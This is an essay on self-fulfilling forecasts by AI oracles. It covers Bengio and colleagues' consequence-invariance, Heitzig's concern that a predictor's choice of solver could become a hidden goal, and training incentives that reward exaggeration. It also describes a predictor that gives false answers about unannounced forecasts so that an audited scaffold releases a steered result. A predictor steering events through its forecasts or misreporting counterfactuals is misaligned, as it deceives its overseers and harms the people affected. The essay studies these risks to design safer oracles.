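The same difficulty affects a larger example in their paper. A predictor acts as a safety check on a mental-health chatbot, and many users would be seriously harmed only if it passed 100 dangerous turns with each of 100 users. If it made each mistake independently with a probability of 1%, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration. Their safety theorem doesn't assume independence, and it shouldn't, because a single bias towards calling conversations safe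 would make the mistakes correlated.

### Consequence-invariance

Swapping success and failure is one relabelling of the future. Bengio and colleagues define a property that covers a whole family of relabellings at once. They begin with a set of possible worlds, each with its complete history, and a prior probability distribution P₀ over them. A consequence shuffle, written σ, is a reversible rearrangement of these worlds that meets two requirements: it leaves the past of every world unchanged, and it turns every event into an event with the same prior probability. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

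Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every shuffle σ and every question whose shuffled version can also be asked. Here Q(y | x) is the predictor's probability for y given x, and σy is the event that y becomes.

The simplest shuffle swaps heads and tails for a fair coin tossed after the oracle answers. An invariant predictor must give heads and tails the same probability. Other shuffles rearrange future random noise, or swap heads and tails in any chosen set of future coin tosses. The paper also includes shuffles that relabel the self-consistent solutions of a performative question, when those solutions have equal prior probability.

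The Bayesian posterior, which is the prior updated on a fixed dataset D, has this property, and the proof is short. The posterior probability of y given x is

P₀(x and y and D) / P₀(x and D).

Now we shuffle x and y. The data belong to the past, so the shuffle leaves them unchanged (σD = D), and we can apply it to everything inside each bracket. A shuffle never changes the prior probability of an event, so the top and bottom of the fraction keep their values, and the ratio stays the same.

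Invariance doesn't imply accuracy, because a predictor that answers 0.5 to everything is also invariant. We also can't expect a real predictor to be invariant during training, because its errors will almost certainly be lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore place the requirement on the training process. The training objective must score a predictor and its shuffled version equally, and each training step must be exactly as likely for one as for the other.

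They argue informally that this rules out training on outcomes. Suppose the objective gives two equally accurate predictors different scores only because one brings about event A and the other brings about event B, where A and B have the same prior probability. If A and B were swapped, the other predictor would score higher. But an invariant objective gives each predictor the same score before and after the swap, so their ranking can't reverse. This is the swap test again, applied to the training objective instead of the oracle's answers.

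### A walk that accurate forecasts could steer

The main example is a random walk, in which a marker on a line of whole numbers moves one place left or right at each step. Before each step, an oracle announces the probability that the marker will move right. If the announced probability is between ¼ and ¾, the marker moves right with exactly that probability. Every announcement in that range is self-consistent, so an oracle could steer the marker by its choice of forecasts without ever making a wrong forecast.

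Consider the shuffle that mirrors the line. It exchanges left and right in the noise that drives the marker and in the announced forecasts. If the prior treats all possible announcements as equally likely, this shuffle preserves it. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

Q(right at z) = 1 − Q(right at −z).

The push to the right at position z is b(z) = Q(right at z) − ½. The condition becomes b(−z) = −b(z), so a push to the right at any position comes with an equal push to the left at the mirror position. An oracle that steers the marker to +5 from every side would have to push right at both 2 and −2. This violates the condition, so no consequence-invariant predictor can steer the marker that way.

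Bengio and colleagues point out that an invariant predictor can still steer the marker to 0. Pushing left on the positive side and right on the negative side satisfies the invariance condition everywhere. If the predictor announces ¼ at every positive position, ¾ at every negative one and ½ at 0, the marker spends about 78% of its time within one place of 0. With no push at all, it would on average be about 80 places away after 10,000 steps. An invariant predictor could also drive the marker outwards to +5 or −5, provided it pulled equally hard towards both.

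The property stops a predictor from preferring one of two mirror-image futures to the other, but not from steering towards something that stays the same when the two are swapped. The founder's case is an example. An oracle that reports whichever self-consistent forecast has the best expected log score gives the same number whether the curve describes success or failure, so the swap test shows no preference between the two. But the oracle's choices still favour worlds that are easier to predict.

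The protection is stronger when more shuffles are available. In a variant of the example, the line is a closed ring, and a random offset added after the oracle is deployed makes every starting position equally likely. Rotations of the ring are then also shuffles. Since no position stays in place under every rotation, an invariant predictor can't drive the marker to any particular position. This version rearranges only the noise and needs no assumption about which forecasts are likely to be announced.

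The version on the line does need an assumption about the prior. Bengio and colleagues show that if the prior assigns probability 1 from the start to the release of one particular self-consistent set of forecasts, the posterior is that set of forecasts. Those forecasts then count as invariant whatever their effects, even if they move the marker to +5. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior.

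The founder's question has much less symmetry than a walk on a line. Swapping success and failure isn't an allowed shuffle, because without a forecast their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The underlying noise can be rearranged in subtler ways, but these may turn "the firm succeeds" into an event that no question in the predictor's language describes, and then the property doesn't limit the answers. The paper calls this dependence on what the language can express a critical caveat but doesn't analyse it.

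Even perfect invariance would cover only the curve the predictor supplies, and someone or something would still have to choose a point on it. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the scaffold, the separate code that decides what to release, and require the choice to follow explicit, audited criteria.

Testing a finished predictor for consequence-invariance is also difficult. To show a violation, a tester must produce a shuffle that moves the relevant events while preserving the logic of an entire world. A tester who finds no violation may not have found the right shuffle. Bengio and colleagues therefore offer consequence-invariance as a specification for designing the training process and accept that it is hard to certify from behaviour alone.

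## The argument that a free choice of procedure becomes a way of steering

A predictor that chooses its own solver and starting point has a preference over outcomes only if it makes these choices because of the futures they lead to. Heitzig worries that a capable system could come to do this. He calls the rule an oracle uses to pick among self-consistent forecasts "a lever it could learn to pull". He also thinks this freedom is plausibly one way a system could acquire a hidden goal, such as a taste for worlds that are easier to predict. Spelled out, the worry needs four premises:

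1. The self-consistent forecasts lead to futures that differ in ways people care about.
2. The search procedure determines which of these forecasts the predictor reports.
3. The predictor can tell, at least roughly, which procedure leads to which forecast.
4. Something makes its choice of procedure depend on where the procedure leads.

If all four are true, the predictor can steer events by choosing how to search, even while giving only correct forecasts.

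### How much a choice of forecasts can change

The founder cares whether her firm has a 10% or a 90% chance, so the first premise holds in her case. But such cases may be rare. Several self-consistent forecasts can exist only if, somewhere in the range of possible forecasts, changing the announced probability changes the actual probability by at least as much, and most forecasts influence people far less than that. One forecast about one startup also gives nobody much power.

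The effects can add up when an oracle answers many questions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* describes a newspaper whose AI announces the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers then decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.6 is unstable. Suppose the newspaper covers twenty such banks, and depositors respond only to the forecast about their own bank. If we leave out 0.6, the AI has two equally accurate answers for each bank, which makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. Announcing 0.1 for every bank leads to two runs on average, while announcing 0.9 for all of them leads to eighteen.

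The AI could also aim for a particular pattern, such as runs at ten named banks and none at the other ten. If it chose between 0.1 and 0.9 by tossing a coin for each bank, every bank would have an even chance of a run, and this pattern would occur about one time in a million. If it instead announces 0.9 for the ten named banks and 0.1 for the rest, none of its forecasts is wrong, and the pattern occurs with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. That is more than 100,000 times as likely as with the coin tosses.

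These numbers overstate the power of a typical oracle. It might answer thousands of questions before twenty of them had two stable answers, and it can only bring about futures that some combination of its answers leads to. Real banks also lend to one another, so a run on one would change the curve for the others, and the number of consistent combinations could be much smaller or larger than a million. But the example shows that an oracle can have a lot of influence overall without having much over any one question.

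### What the procedure decides

The second premise is the most secure because the calculations for the founder show it directly. Newton's method and repeated substitution give different predictions even when they start from the same number.

Someone might object that many learning systems never settle on a self-consistent forecast. If drivers overreact to traffic forecasts, a predictor that keeps correcting itself can alternate between "busy" and "clear" indefinitely. What it reports then depends on when it stops, so the procedure still affects what happens. But its forecast will be wrong, and an ordinary check of forecasts against outcomes could reveal the problem.

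The premise also doesn't specify who chooses the procedure. If the operators fix the whole procedure in advance, it still determines the answer, but the predictor has nothing left to choose.

### Knowing where a search will end

The third premise faces a serious objection from the theory of computation. Finding out where a search ends may take as much computation as running it, and Goldberg and colleagues proved that following a prescribed path to its end can require an extreme amount of computing. Even on the founder's simple curve, moving the start of Newton's method from 0.40 to 0.41 changes the answer from 0.1 to 0.9. A predictor that wanted a particular result usually couldn't work out in advance which procedure would produce it.

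The predictor could, however, run several searches and keep one result. Three short runs of Newton's method, starting from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, find all three of the founder's forecasts. For twenty separate banks, it would need only about forty searches, two for each.

Steering takes more searches if the banks affect one another, because each search then returns a forecast for all twenty at once. Suppose there are still a million consistent combinations and each search is equally likely to find any of them. A search would return 0.9 for at least sixteen banks about once in 170 attempts, and for all twenty about once in a million. So a predictor could raise the expected number of runs from ten to about fifteen with a couple of hundred searches, but complete control would take about a million.

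This reply makes the argument depend more heavily on the fourth premise. A predictor that ran 170 searches and always reported the first result would steer nothing. To steer, it has to compare the results and keep one for what it leads to. (Deciding which searches to run and when to stop is a small goal-directed task in itself, but the goal could simply be to finish the calculation.)

Steering may also happen even if the predictor has no foresight. If developers try many procedures and keep those that produced good results, they can favour procedures that lead to certain futures, even though neither they nor the predictors worked out where each would lead.

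### A score that rewards predictable worlds

A solver has no preference about where it ends up, so the fourth premise requires another source for the preference. An obvious candidate is the score that developers use to train the predictor.

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty when forecasts can't affect events, but the expected score of an honest forecast still depends on the forecast probability, p. For every strictly proper rule, this expected score is a curve in p that bends upwards, so among several self-consistent forecasts, the lowest or the highest always scores best. In the founder's case, the logarithmic score gives 0.1 and 0.9 the same expected score, as does every proper rule that treats success and failure alike. A proper rule that treats them differently can favour one of the two forecasts.

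A small change to an ordinary rule shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a predictor loses (1 − p)² points if the firm succeeds and p² points if it fails. An honest forecast of p then loses p(1 − p) points on average, which is the same for 0.1 and 0.9. Now add a bonus of one point whenever the firm succeeds. If the forecast can't affect the firm, the bonus makes no difference to which forecast is best, so the rule is still strictly proper. But the average score for an honest forecast becomes

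p − p(1 − p) = p².

A forecast of 0.9 now earns 0.81 points and a forecast of 0.1 earns 0.01. If a predictor takes its own influence into account, the new rule rewards it for making the firm succeed. A bonus for failure would instead reward it for making the firm fail. Both rules would pass the usual test for rewarding honesty.

### When exaggeration scores better than honesty

The score can also lead the predictor away from self-consistent forecasts altogether. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* proves that this can happen under every strictly proper rule, even when only one self-consistent forecast exists. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the chance it produces, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1.

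A small exaggeration reduces accuracy very little, because the expected score is nearly flat around the honest forecast. But it also moves the event a little closer to certainty, which makes the event easier to predict. While the exaggeration is small, this gain is larger than the loss.

Suppose a firm's chance of success is 0.525 + 0.25p after a predictor announces a forecast of p. The firm responds only weakly to the forecast, and the only self-consistent forecast is 0.7, which has an expected squared error of 0.210. If the predictor announces 0.8 instead, the firm's chance rises to 0.725 and the expected squared error falls to 0.205. The forecast of 0.8 scores better than the honest one even though it is 7.5 percentage points too high.

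The paper also limits how far a predictor can gain by exaggerating. For one event scored by squared error, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting chance is at most

L × |p − ½|,

where L is the largest slope of the reaction function. If L is below 1, the distance from the best-scoring forecast to the self-consistent one is at most L/(1 − L) × |p − ½|. The firm above reaches both limits exactly: 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, and one third of 0.3 is 0.1.

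In simulations of a single event with straight-line reactions, the worst cases reached these limits for slopes up to 0.5. At higher slopes the largest errors shrank, because the event followed the announcement more closely and no forecast could go beyond 0 or 1. Another simulation used 1,000 random linear reactions for questions with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the calculations finished in time. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.100 from the true probabilities and 0.152 from the self-consistent forecast, measured as the straight-line distance between two lists of five probabilities. These were toy reactions, so the averages don't estimate how wrong a real oracle would be, but they show that large errors don't require an unusual reaction function.

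According to a new calculation from the first founder's curve, an oracle that maximises its expected logarithmic score would give her a forecast of about 0.975. Her real chance of success would then be about 0.944, and the oracle's expected score would be −0.232, compared with −0.325 for an honest forecast of 0.1 or 0.9. The best forecast at the lower end is about 0.021, which gives the firm a 6% chance and scores −0.255. The two honest forecasts tie, but an oracle that may exaggerate scores best with the high forecast, which steers the firm towards success.

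This kind of steering leaves evidence, because the forecasts are wrong. If an oracle told a few hundred identical founders that they had a 97.5% chance of success, about 94% would succeed, and an auditor could probably tell that the forecasts were too high. An oracle that chose only among the exact self-consistent forecasts would leave no such evidence.

Changing the scoring rule solves only part of the problem. For an event with two outcomes, the paper constructs rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as we like, provided we know a limit on the slope of the reaction function. These rules make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. For a human forecaster, the reward for accuracy might have to be millions of dollars near a probability of two thirds and only a few cents near one half. The paper proves that any rule with such a strong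 guarantee has this drawback. The rules in the proof also give higher scores to higher honest forecasts, so an honest forecast of 0.9 would still score better than one of 0.1. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function with a given slope limit.

This argument applies only if something maximises the score while taking into account the forecast's effect on the event. The stop-gradient method leaves that effect out. A prediction market can also come close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has little weight in it, since no trader can then profit much by influencing the event. Heitzig notes a similar condition for his own design, in which a trained network estimates how people will react to possible reports and a separate search chooses the report. The developers grade the network on accuracy alone, as long as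 no training signal passes back through the choice of report.

### Selection that brings out an incentive

Even if a training method ignores a forecast's effects, the people or programs that select among training runs may take them into account. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in small artificial environments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner could score higher by behaving in some way but its learning algorithm wouldn't lead it to, and "revealed" if a change to the algorithm would.

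In one test, a learner predicts two random quantities that each average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but later reduces it by the other quantity's full variance. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent, which makes small corrections to reduce the current error, almost never made this false prediction.

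The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and randomly changes their settings. The score and the training method for each learner stayed the same, so each was still trained to reduce only its current error. But a learner that happened to predict above 0.5 got better scores later, so the selection process copied it. With large populations, the learners often ended up making the false prediction.

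Their second test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past choice. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set up the agents to maximize only their score in the current round, so they should have defected. With ordinary training they did, but with population-based training and large populations they often cooperated.

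The agents cooperated even when selection took place after every round, so scores never accumulated. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favored cooperation because of a correlation between rounds. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to have a higher score in this one. To test this idea, they trained agents without an outer selection process, using Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings. In three of five runs, the agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. So making a learner short-sighted doesn't guarantee that it will ignore its own influence on the future.

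The third experiment simulated a news site. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar articles, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, it caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below.

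The researchers also tried moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from its influence. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in the first two tests, although one arrangement with only ten learners still led to cooperation up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

These learners were tiny, and the agent in the prisoner's dilemma had only one adjustable number. The researchers designed every environment to allow influence. We therefore can't infer from the results how often large predictors would acquire such behaviour. The results do show that a harmless learning rule can be used within a selection process that rewards influence, and this could also happen when developers choose a solver.

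Suppose developers test two starting points on founders who each have two stable forecasts, 0.3 and 0.9. The low start always leads to 0.3 and the high start to 0.9. All the forecasts are correct, but their expected logarithmic scores are −0.611 and −0.325, because an outcome with a 90% chance is easier to predict than one with a 30% chance. After about thirty founders for each setting, the difference in scores would be about twice its standard error. A developer who kept the better-scoring setting would have chosen a 90% chance of success for later founders over a 30% chance, perhaps without noticing that the test had changed what happened to the firms.

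With stable forecasts at 0.1 and 0.7, the same comparison would choose probable failure.

### A reward for quick answers

Developers often want a predictor to save computing time, and this can also affect the outcome. On the first founder's curve, repeated substitution takes about 7 rounds to shrink a small error to a hundredth of its size near 0.1, and about 20 near 0.9. If developers penalized the predictor for each round, a starting point that led to 0.1 would usually incur a smaller penalty. Both forecasts have the same expected logarithmic score, so the penalty could lead the predictor to choose 0.1, the forecast under which the founder will probably fail.

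Repeated substitution converges quickly where the reaction function is nearly flat, so a penalty on computing time would favour futures in which people barely respond to small changes in the forecast. If the predictor also had to simulate those futures in detail, the penalty could favour simpler ones, since a closed bank takes less work to simulate than one that is still trading.

But the two stable forecasts might take nearly the same time to find. A predictor that had seen many similar firms could start close to either one and confirm it within a few rounds. The effect of a time penalty on the outcome would depend on how good those first guesses were, and a developer could measure it by changing the penalty and checking whether the forecasts changed.

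### Drifting into self-fulfilling forecasts

In the cases above, someone rewards the predictor or selects among predictors. In 2019 Abram Demski and John Maxwell, who both write about AI safety online, debated whether a predictor could come to make self-fulfilling forecasts without searching for them. Their example was Predict-O-Matic, a machine Demski had invented for a story.

Maxwell expected such a machine to treat itself as one more object in the world, with no special reason to ask which forecasts would come true because it had made them. Demski replied that the search could happen through the machine's interactions with its users. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next forecast makes the behaviour more regular still. The machine and the user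 can reach a self-fulfilling forecast without either looking for one.

In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell largely accepts that self-awareness isn't necessary. He imagines a predictor that drafts a story about the future and revises it until it seems plausible. The story includes another machine whose forecasts have always come true. If the draft has that machine announce one result and a different result follow, the story is implausible, so the predictor revises the announcement. The new announcement changes what people in the story do, so the predictor revises the result as well, and it stops when the two agree.

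In the discussion that followed, Maxwell became less sure that this would always happen, since each revision might undo the benefit of the last. But he still thought that a self-consistent story would be among the most plausible, so a good search would tend to find it. He also described a version without revision, in which a predictor keeps a million partial stories, each with a different forecast by the other machine, and discards the least likely as it extends them. This leaves only the stories in which the forecast comes true.

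Maxwell's examples show how a predictor can reach a self-consistent forecast by accident, but not why it would favour one such forecast over another. A retraction at the top of the post *Predictors as Agents* explains why it might not. Suppose a predictor generates one future at a time instead of giving probabilities. It generates future A 70% of the time and future B 30% of the time, and whichever it generates comes true. Its training data then contain A and B in the same proportions, so training does not push it to change them. Even if B is easier to predict, training improves its descriptions of A and B without making B more common.

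This conclusion depends on forecasts of success and failure coming true equally reliably. Suppose that when the predictor announces success for a firm, the firm succeeds 95% of the time, and when it announces failure, the firm always fails. If the predictor starts by announcing success 70% of the time, 66.5% of the firms succeed. After retraining on these results, it announces success 66.5% of the time, and the share falls by a twentieth of its value each round. After fifty rounds, it announces success for about 5% of firms.

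Repeated retraining has steered almost all the firms towards failure, because an announcement of failure comes true more reliably than an announcement of success. Nobody rewarded the predictor for failed firms, and it only copied the frequencies in its data. If announcements of success had been more reliable, the firms would have drifted towards success instead. Developers could prevent the drift by training only on data that the predictor hadn't influenced. Removing the predictor's freedom to choose its solver wouldn't be enough, since a predictor without that freedom could still drift.

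### Unaccountable discretion and hidden goals

The argument supports two conclusions. The weaker one is that a predictor with a free choice of procedure has discretion for which nobody can hold it accountable. This requires only that the self-consistent forecasts lead to importantly different futures and that the procedure determines which forecast the predictor gives. It would be true even if the predictor chose its procedure at random.

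Suppose the newspaper's AI announces a 0.9 chance of a run on a bank, and the bank fails. A depositor asks why the paper didn't publish 0.1, which would also have been correct. The editors can show that the forecast was accurate, but they can explain the choice of 0.9 only by pointing to the number where the solver happened to start, which doesn't justify closing a bank. If nobody recorded that number, they can't explain the choice at all.

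The stronger conclusion, that the predictor has a hidden goal, also requires its choice of procedure to depend on the futures that follow. Either the predictor must be able to compare those futures, or training must already have favoured procedures that tend to produce some of them. In the second case, the predictor might be left with only a fixed habit of starting high, which is a goal in the sense defined earlier only if swapping the consequences would change it.

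The theorems and experiments make the fourth premise plausible for some training methods, especially those that score a predictor on events it has influenced. Freedom to choose a solver gives the predictor a way to pursue a goal that comes from somewhere else, perhaps from the scoring rule, from selection among learners, or from something it picked up earlier in training. The results don't show that this freedom creates a goal.

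The two conclusions also call for different remedies. Changing the scoring rule or stopping training on influenced outcomes may remove a source of hidden goals, but the solver's starting point would still determine which banks fail. Taking the choice of procedure away from the predictor removes its discretion over that outcome and also prevents a predictor that has already acquired a goal from using the choice to pursue it, but someone else then has to choose the procedure.

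## Selection rules fixed in advance by someone else

In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor only estimates probabilities, and the scaffold chooses the search procedure and the forecast. People can read the scaffold line by line, unlike a trained network.

### What the predictor answers and what the scaffold decides

When the founder asks about her firm, the scaffold puts hypothetical questions to the predictor. What chance of success would the firm have if we announced 0.4? What if we announced 0.5? Each question has a single answer, and together the answers trace out the predictor's estimate of the reaction function. The scaffold then looks for a number q that satisfies

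q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Here Q is the predictor, y is the event, x is the context, and Q̃ is the forecast the scaffold releases. This is the same self-consistency condition as before, with the predictor's estimate in place of the true curve g.

The "do" notation, which comes from the study of causation, separates what an announcement causes from what it reveals. Someone who hears an oracle announce 0.9 may conclude that the oracle had good evidence about the firm, and so think better of the firm even if no investor reacts. A predictor that reasoned this way about its own announcements could make almost any number look correct, because announcing 0.9 would count as evidence that the firm deserves 0.9. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that a hypothetical announcement change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past.

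Several solutions appear only once the scaffold has put the answers together, so the scaffold has to choose among them. The paper's Requirement 5.19 covers this choice. It states that every selection made outside the predictor must follow explicit, audited criteria, and it lists some acceptable ones:

- the training objective and other measures computed on fixed data
- the residual, which is the gap between a candidate forecast and the chance it would produce
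- fixed sets of tests
- the predictor's own estimates of harm, so that the scaffold may prefer the safer candidate

The scaffold can also release no forecast. Before release, a guardrail queries the predictor for the probability of some specified harm with the forecast and without it. It withholds the forecast if the forecast would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. Suppose the designers count the failure of the founder's firm as the harm. The firm fails with probability 0.6 without a forecast and 0.9 with a forecast of 0.1, so that forecast raises the log-odds of failure from 0.41 to 2.20, an increase of 1.79. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold it, and the founder would keep her baseline 0.4 chance of success. A forecast of 0.9 would pass because it makes failure less likely.

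### What each rule favours

The table applies some candidate rules to the founder's curve. The figures in this section are again new calculations from Heitzig's formula, unless another source is cited.

| Rule | Forecast | What the rule favours |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated substitution from the baseline | 0.1 | The direction in which an announcement of the baseline pushes people |
| Smallest residual, forecasts stored in 7 bits | about 0.90 | Solutions that survive rounding |
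| Smallest residual, forecasts stored in 8 bits | about 0.80 | Solutions that survive rounding |
| Lowest predicted harm, where the harm is the firm's failure | 0.9 | The firm |
| Lowest predicted harm, where the harm is investors losing over a million | 0.1 | The investors |
| Equal draw among all solutions | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 | Solutions that come in clusters |

Fixing the starting point and solver in advance requires no judgement about outcomes. However, starting from the baseline amplifies whatever reaction the baseline forecast would cause, even though it seems the natural place to start. The founder's baseline is 0.4, which reflects her mediocre prospects without a forecast. Her investors take 0.4 as bad news, so the search moves down, never reaches 0.9, and settles on a forecast that makes her prospects poor.

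One could instead report the stable forecast closest to the baseline. For this founder that is also 0.1. But the rule switches to 0.9 once the baseline passes 0.5, the midpoint between the two, while her investors' reaction changes direction only at 0.8. Heitzig rejects a similar rule for oracles that report ranges, partly because the midpoint has nothing to do with how people respond.

All three of the founder's solutions have a residual of zero, so the residual can't decide between them, even though it seems the most neutral criterion in Requirement 5.19. In practice, rounding breaks the tie. Bengio and colleagues store each forecast as a binary number with a fixed number of digits, and none of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 has an exact binary form. With 7 binary digits, the candidate with the smallest residual is 115/128, or about 0.898. With 8 digits it is 205/256, or about 0.801. With 9 digits it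 is again the candidate near 0.9, and with 10 the one near 0.8. The solution at 0.1 loses every time because the error grows fastest when a forecast is rounded away from it.

Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to announce the number with roughly the smallest residual when no self-consistent forecast exists. In the earlier example, a health ministry launches a vaccination campaign whenever the forecast chance of an epidemic reaches a threshold, which cuts the real chance from 0.9 to 0.1. If the threshold is 0.45, announcing 0.45 leaves a residual of 0.35, and any lower number leaves more than 0.45, so the scaffold announces 0.45 and the ministry launches the campaign. If the threshold is 0.55, the scaffold minimizes the residual by announcing a number just under 0.55, so the ministry does nothing and the epidemic probably happens. Both forecasts are badly wrong, and a rule based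 only on accuracy determines whether an epidemic is likely.

The training objective and measures of calibration on past data don't help choose among the candidates, because they evaluate the predictor, and all the candidates come from the same predictor.

A random draw prevents anyone from aiming at a particular outcome, provided that the predictor can't influence or foresee the draw. For the twenty banks described earlier, any planned pattern of runs would be about as unlikely as it would be with coin tosses. But the rule must also specify how the draw is made, because this affects the founder's average chance of success. An equal draw among her three solutions gives 0.6, and a draw between the two stable ones gives 0.5. Starting repeated substitution from a random point between 0 and 1 gives 0.26, because four-fifths of the starting points lead to 0.1. An equal draw also favors regions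 where several solutions lie close together. If the predictor's curve had a small ripple near the top that added solutions at 0.91 and 0.92, four of the five possible results would be high. Two founders in identical positions could also receive opposite forecasts, which the operators would have to justify to the one who got 0.1.

### An open preference against harm

The harm rule differs from the others because it selects forecasts by their consequences. By the swap test, it has a preference over outcomes. Bengio and colleagues accept this. If the whole system needs a preference, they want it to be in the scaffold, where people can read it and object to it.

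Their position has considerable merit. Suppose a newspaper could announce either a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run, and either forecast would be accurate once published. A rule that ignored the difference in harm would sometimes cause runs that the newspaper could have avoided with an equally accurate forecast. With the harm rule, the editors can give a reason for their choice that depositors would understand.

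Heitzig counts any rule that picks one self-consistent answer as discretion, and picking an answer to serve an external objective is exactly what he wants to remove. Even when someone else writes the harm rule, the predictor's own estimates of harm determine which answer is chosen. The rule also turns the scaffold into a small planner. With twenty banks and two stable forecasts for each, it searches about a million combinations for the one with the least harm.

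A planner needs a good definition of harm, because the definition can change which number in the table the rule reports. Suppose investors put more than a million into the firm if they hear 0.8 or 0.9, but not if they hear 0.1. If harm means the firm failing, the rule reports 0.9. If it means investors losing more than a million, the rule reports 0.1, since they can't lose money they never invested. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition to the designers. They write that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human aims. They argue that theirs needn't be that good, because only the guardrail and their analysis use it.

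That argument works better for a guardrail than for a tie-break. A guardrail with an imperfect definition of harm will let some harmful forecasts through and block some harmless ones. A tie-break picks the candidate that scores best under the definition, and the more candidates there are, the more likely it is to pick one that scores well only because the definition omits something. This hardly matters for one founder with three candidates, but it might matter a lot for a million combinations of forecasts about banks. In that case, the harm rule is easier to defend as a veto on the worst candidates than as a search for the best one.

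### Fixing the rule before anyone sees the candidates

Suppose the operators look at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 before deciding which rule to apply. They can then get whichever forecast they want and give a respectable reason for it. They can justify 0.1 as the closest to the baseline, 0.8 as the closest to even odds, and 0.9 by citing the harm to the firm's employees. In each case, an auditor would find that the operators had correctly followed an explicit criterion.

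Psychologists have measured a similar effect. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated experiments in which there was no true difference to find, then varied a few ordinary choices after the data were in, such as which of two measures to report and whether to collect more observations. With four such choices combined, the share of experiments with a "significant" result rose from 5% to about 61%. Many journals now encourage researchers to register their analysis before they collect data.

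An oracle's operators could do the same by publishing the scaffold's code, including the starting point, solver, tolerance and tie-break, before anyone asks a question. Users could then run the code themselves to confirm that it gives the announced forecast, though they would still have to trust the predictor's answers.

### A false curve and a true forecast

Suppose the published rule is repeated substitution from the baseline of 0.4. On the founder's true curve this leads to 0.1. Now suppose that the predictor overstates how well people would respond to announcements between 0.4 and 0.9:

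| Hypothetical announcement | True chance of success | Chance the predictor reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.308 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.580 |
| 0.6 | 0.542 | 0.660 |
| 0.7 | 0.674 | 0.740 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.820 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The scaffold inputs 0.4 and the predictor returns 0.5. It then inputs 0.5, gets 0.58, and continues using each answer as the next input. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.9, so after 28 rounds the search is within 0.001 of it. The scaffold announces 0.9, the investors respond to the announcement, and the firm has a 0.9 chance of success.

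The scaffold followed its rule exactly. The forecast is also accurate, so the predictor's record looks excellent. Its false answers concern what would have happened after announcements that nobody made, so no outcome can show that they are false. Heitzig lists this problem among his open questions.

The predictor needs only one false answer, rather than false answers across the whole range. If it answers 0.81 to the first question instead of 0.308, the search lands just above the threshold at 0.8, and truthful answers then lead it to 0.9. It could instead give 0.81 as the founder's baseline and answer every other question truthfully. The baseline describes what happens if the oracle stays silent, so that answer also goes untested whenever the oracle announces something.

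The harm rule has the same weakness. In the newspaper's bank example, the self-consistent forecasts for a run are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the rule should report 0.1. But if the predictor falsely claims that announcing 0.1 or 0.6 would cause panic, only 0.9 looks self-consistent. The guardrail then compares 0.9 with silence, so the predictor must also falsely claim that the bank would probably fail without a forecast. The scaffold then announces 0.9, and the run probably follows, as forecast.

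A predictor might give such answers because it has a goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training makes this unlikely, because it never rewards a predictor for the effects of its forecasts and because predictors that make many coordinated errors in a harmful direction are rare. But they restrict this argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones. Causing runs at twenty banks would require dozens of false answers that all erred in the same direction. A wrong forecast for one founder requires only a single large error, which an ordinary predictor could make by accident.

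Honest uncertainty can have a similar effect. Suppose the predictor has little evidence about how investors respond to middling forecasts, and considers the true curve and the optimistic curve in the table equally likely. Its honest answer to each hypothetical question is then the average of the two curves. For 0.4 that average is about 0.404, and the search rises slowly to about 0.45, which solves the averaged equation but neither of the original ones. The firm's real chance after the announcement is 0.36 if the first curve is right and 0.54 if the second is. If the predictor instead gives the optimistic curve a probability of 55%, the search continues past 0.45 to 0.9, so a slight change of opinion about announcements that nobody has tried doubles the forecast.

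### Testing the answers that nobody announced

The most direct precaution is to give the predictor no incentive to misreport. Bengio and colleagues do this by training on a fixed dataset, to which they may add later observations only for a future training run. They also want the training data to include small artificial situations in which a forecast influences an event, so that the predictor learns how announcing a forecast can affect events. They require future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, so that the predictor can apply what it has learned.

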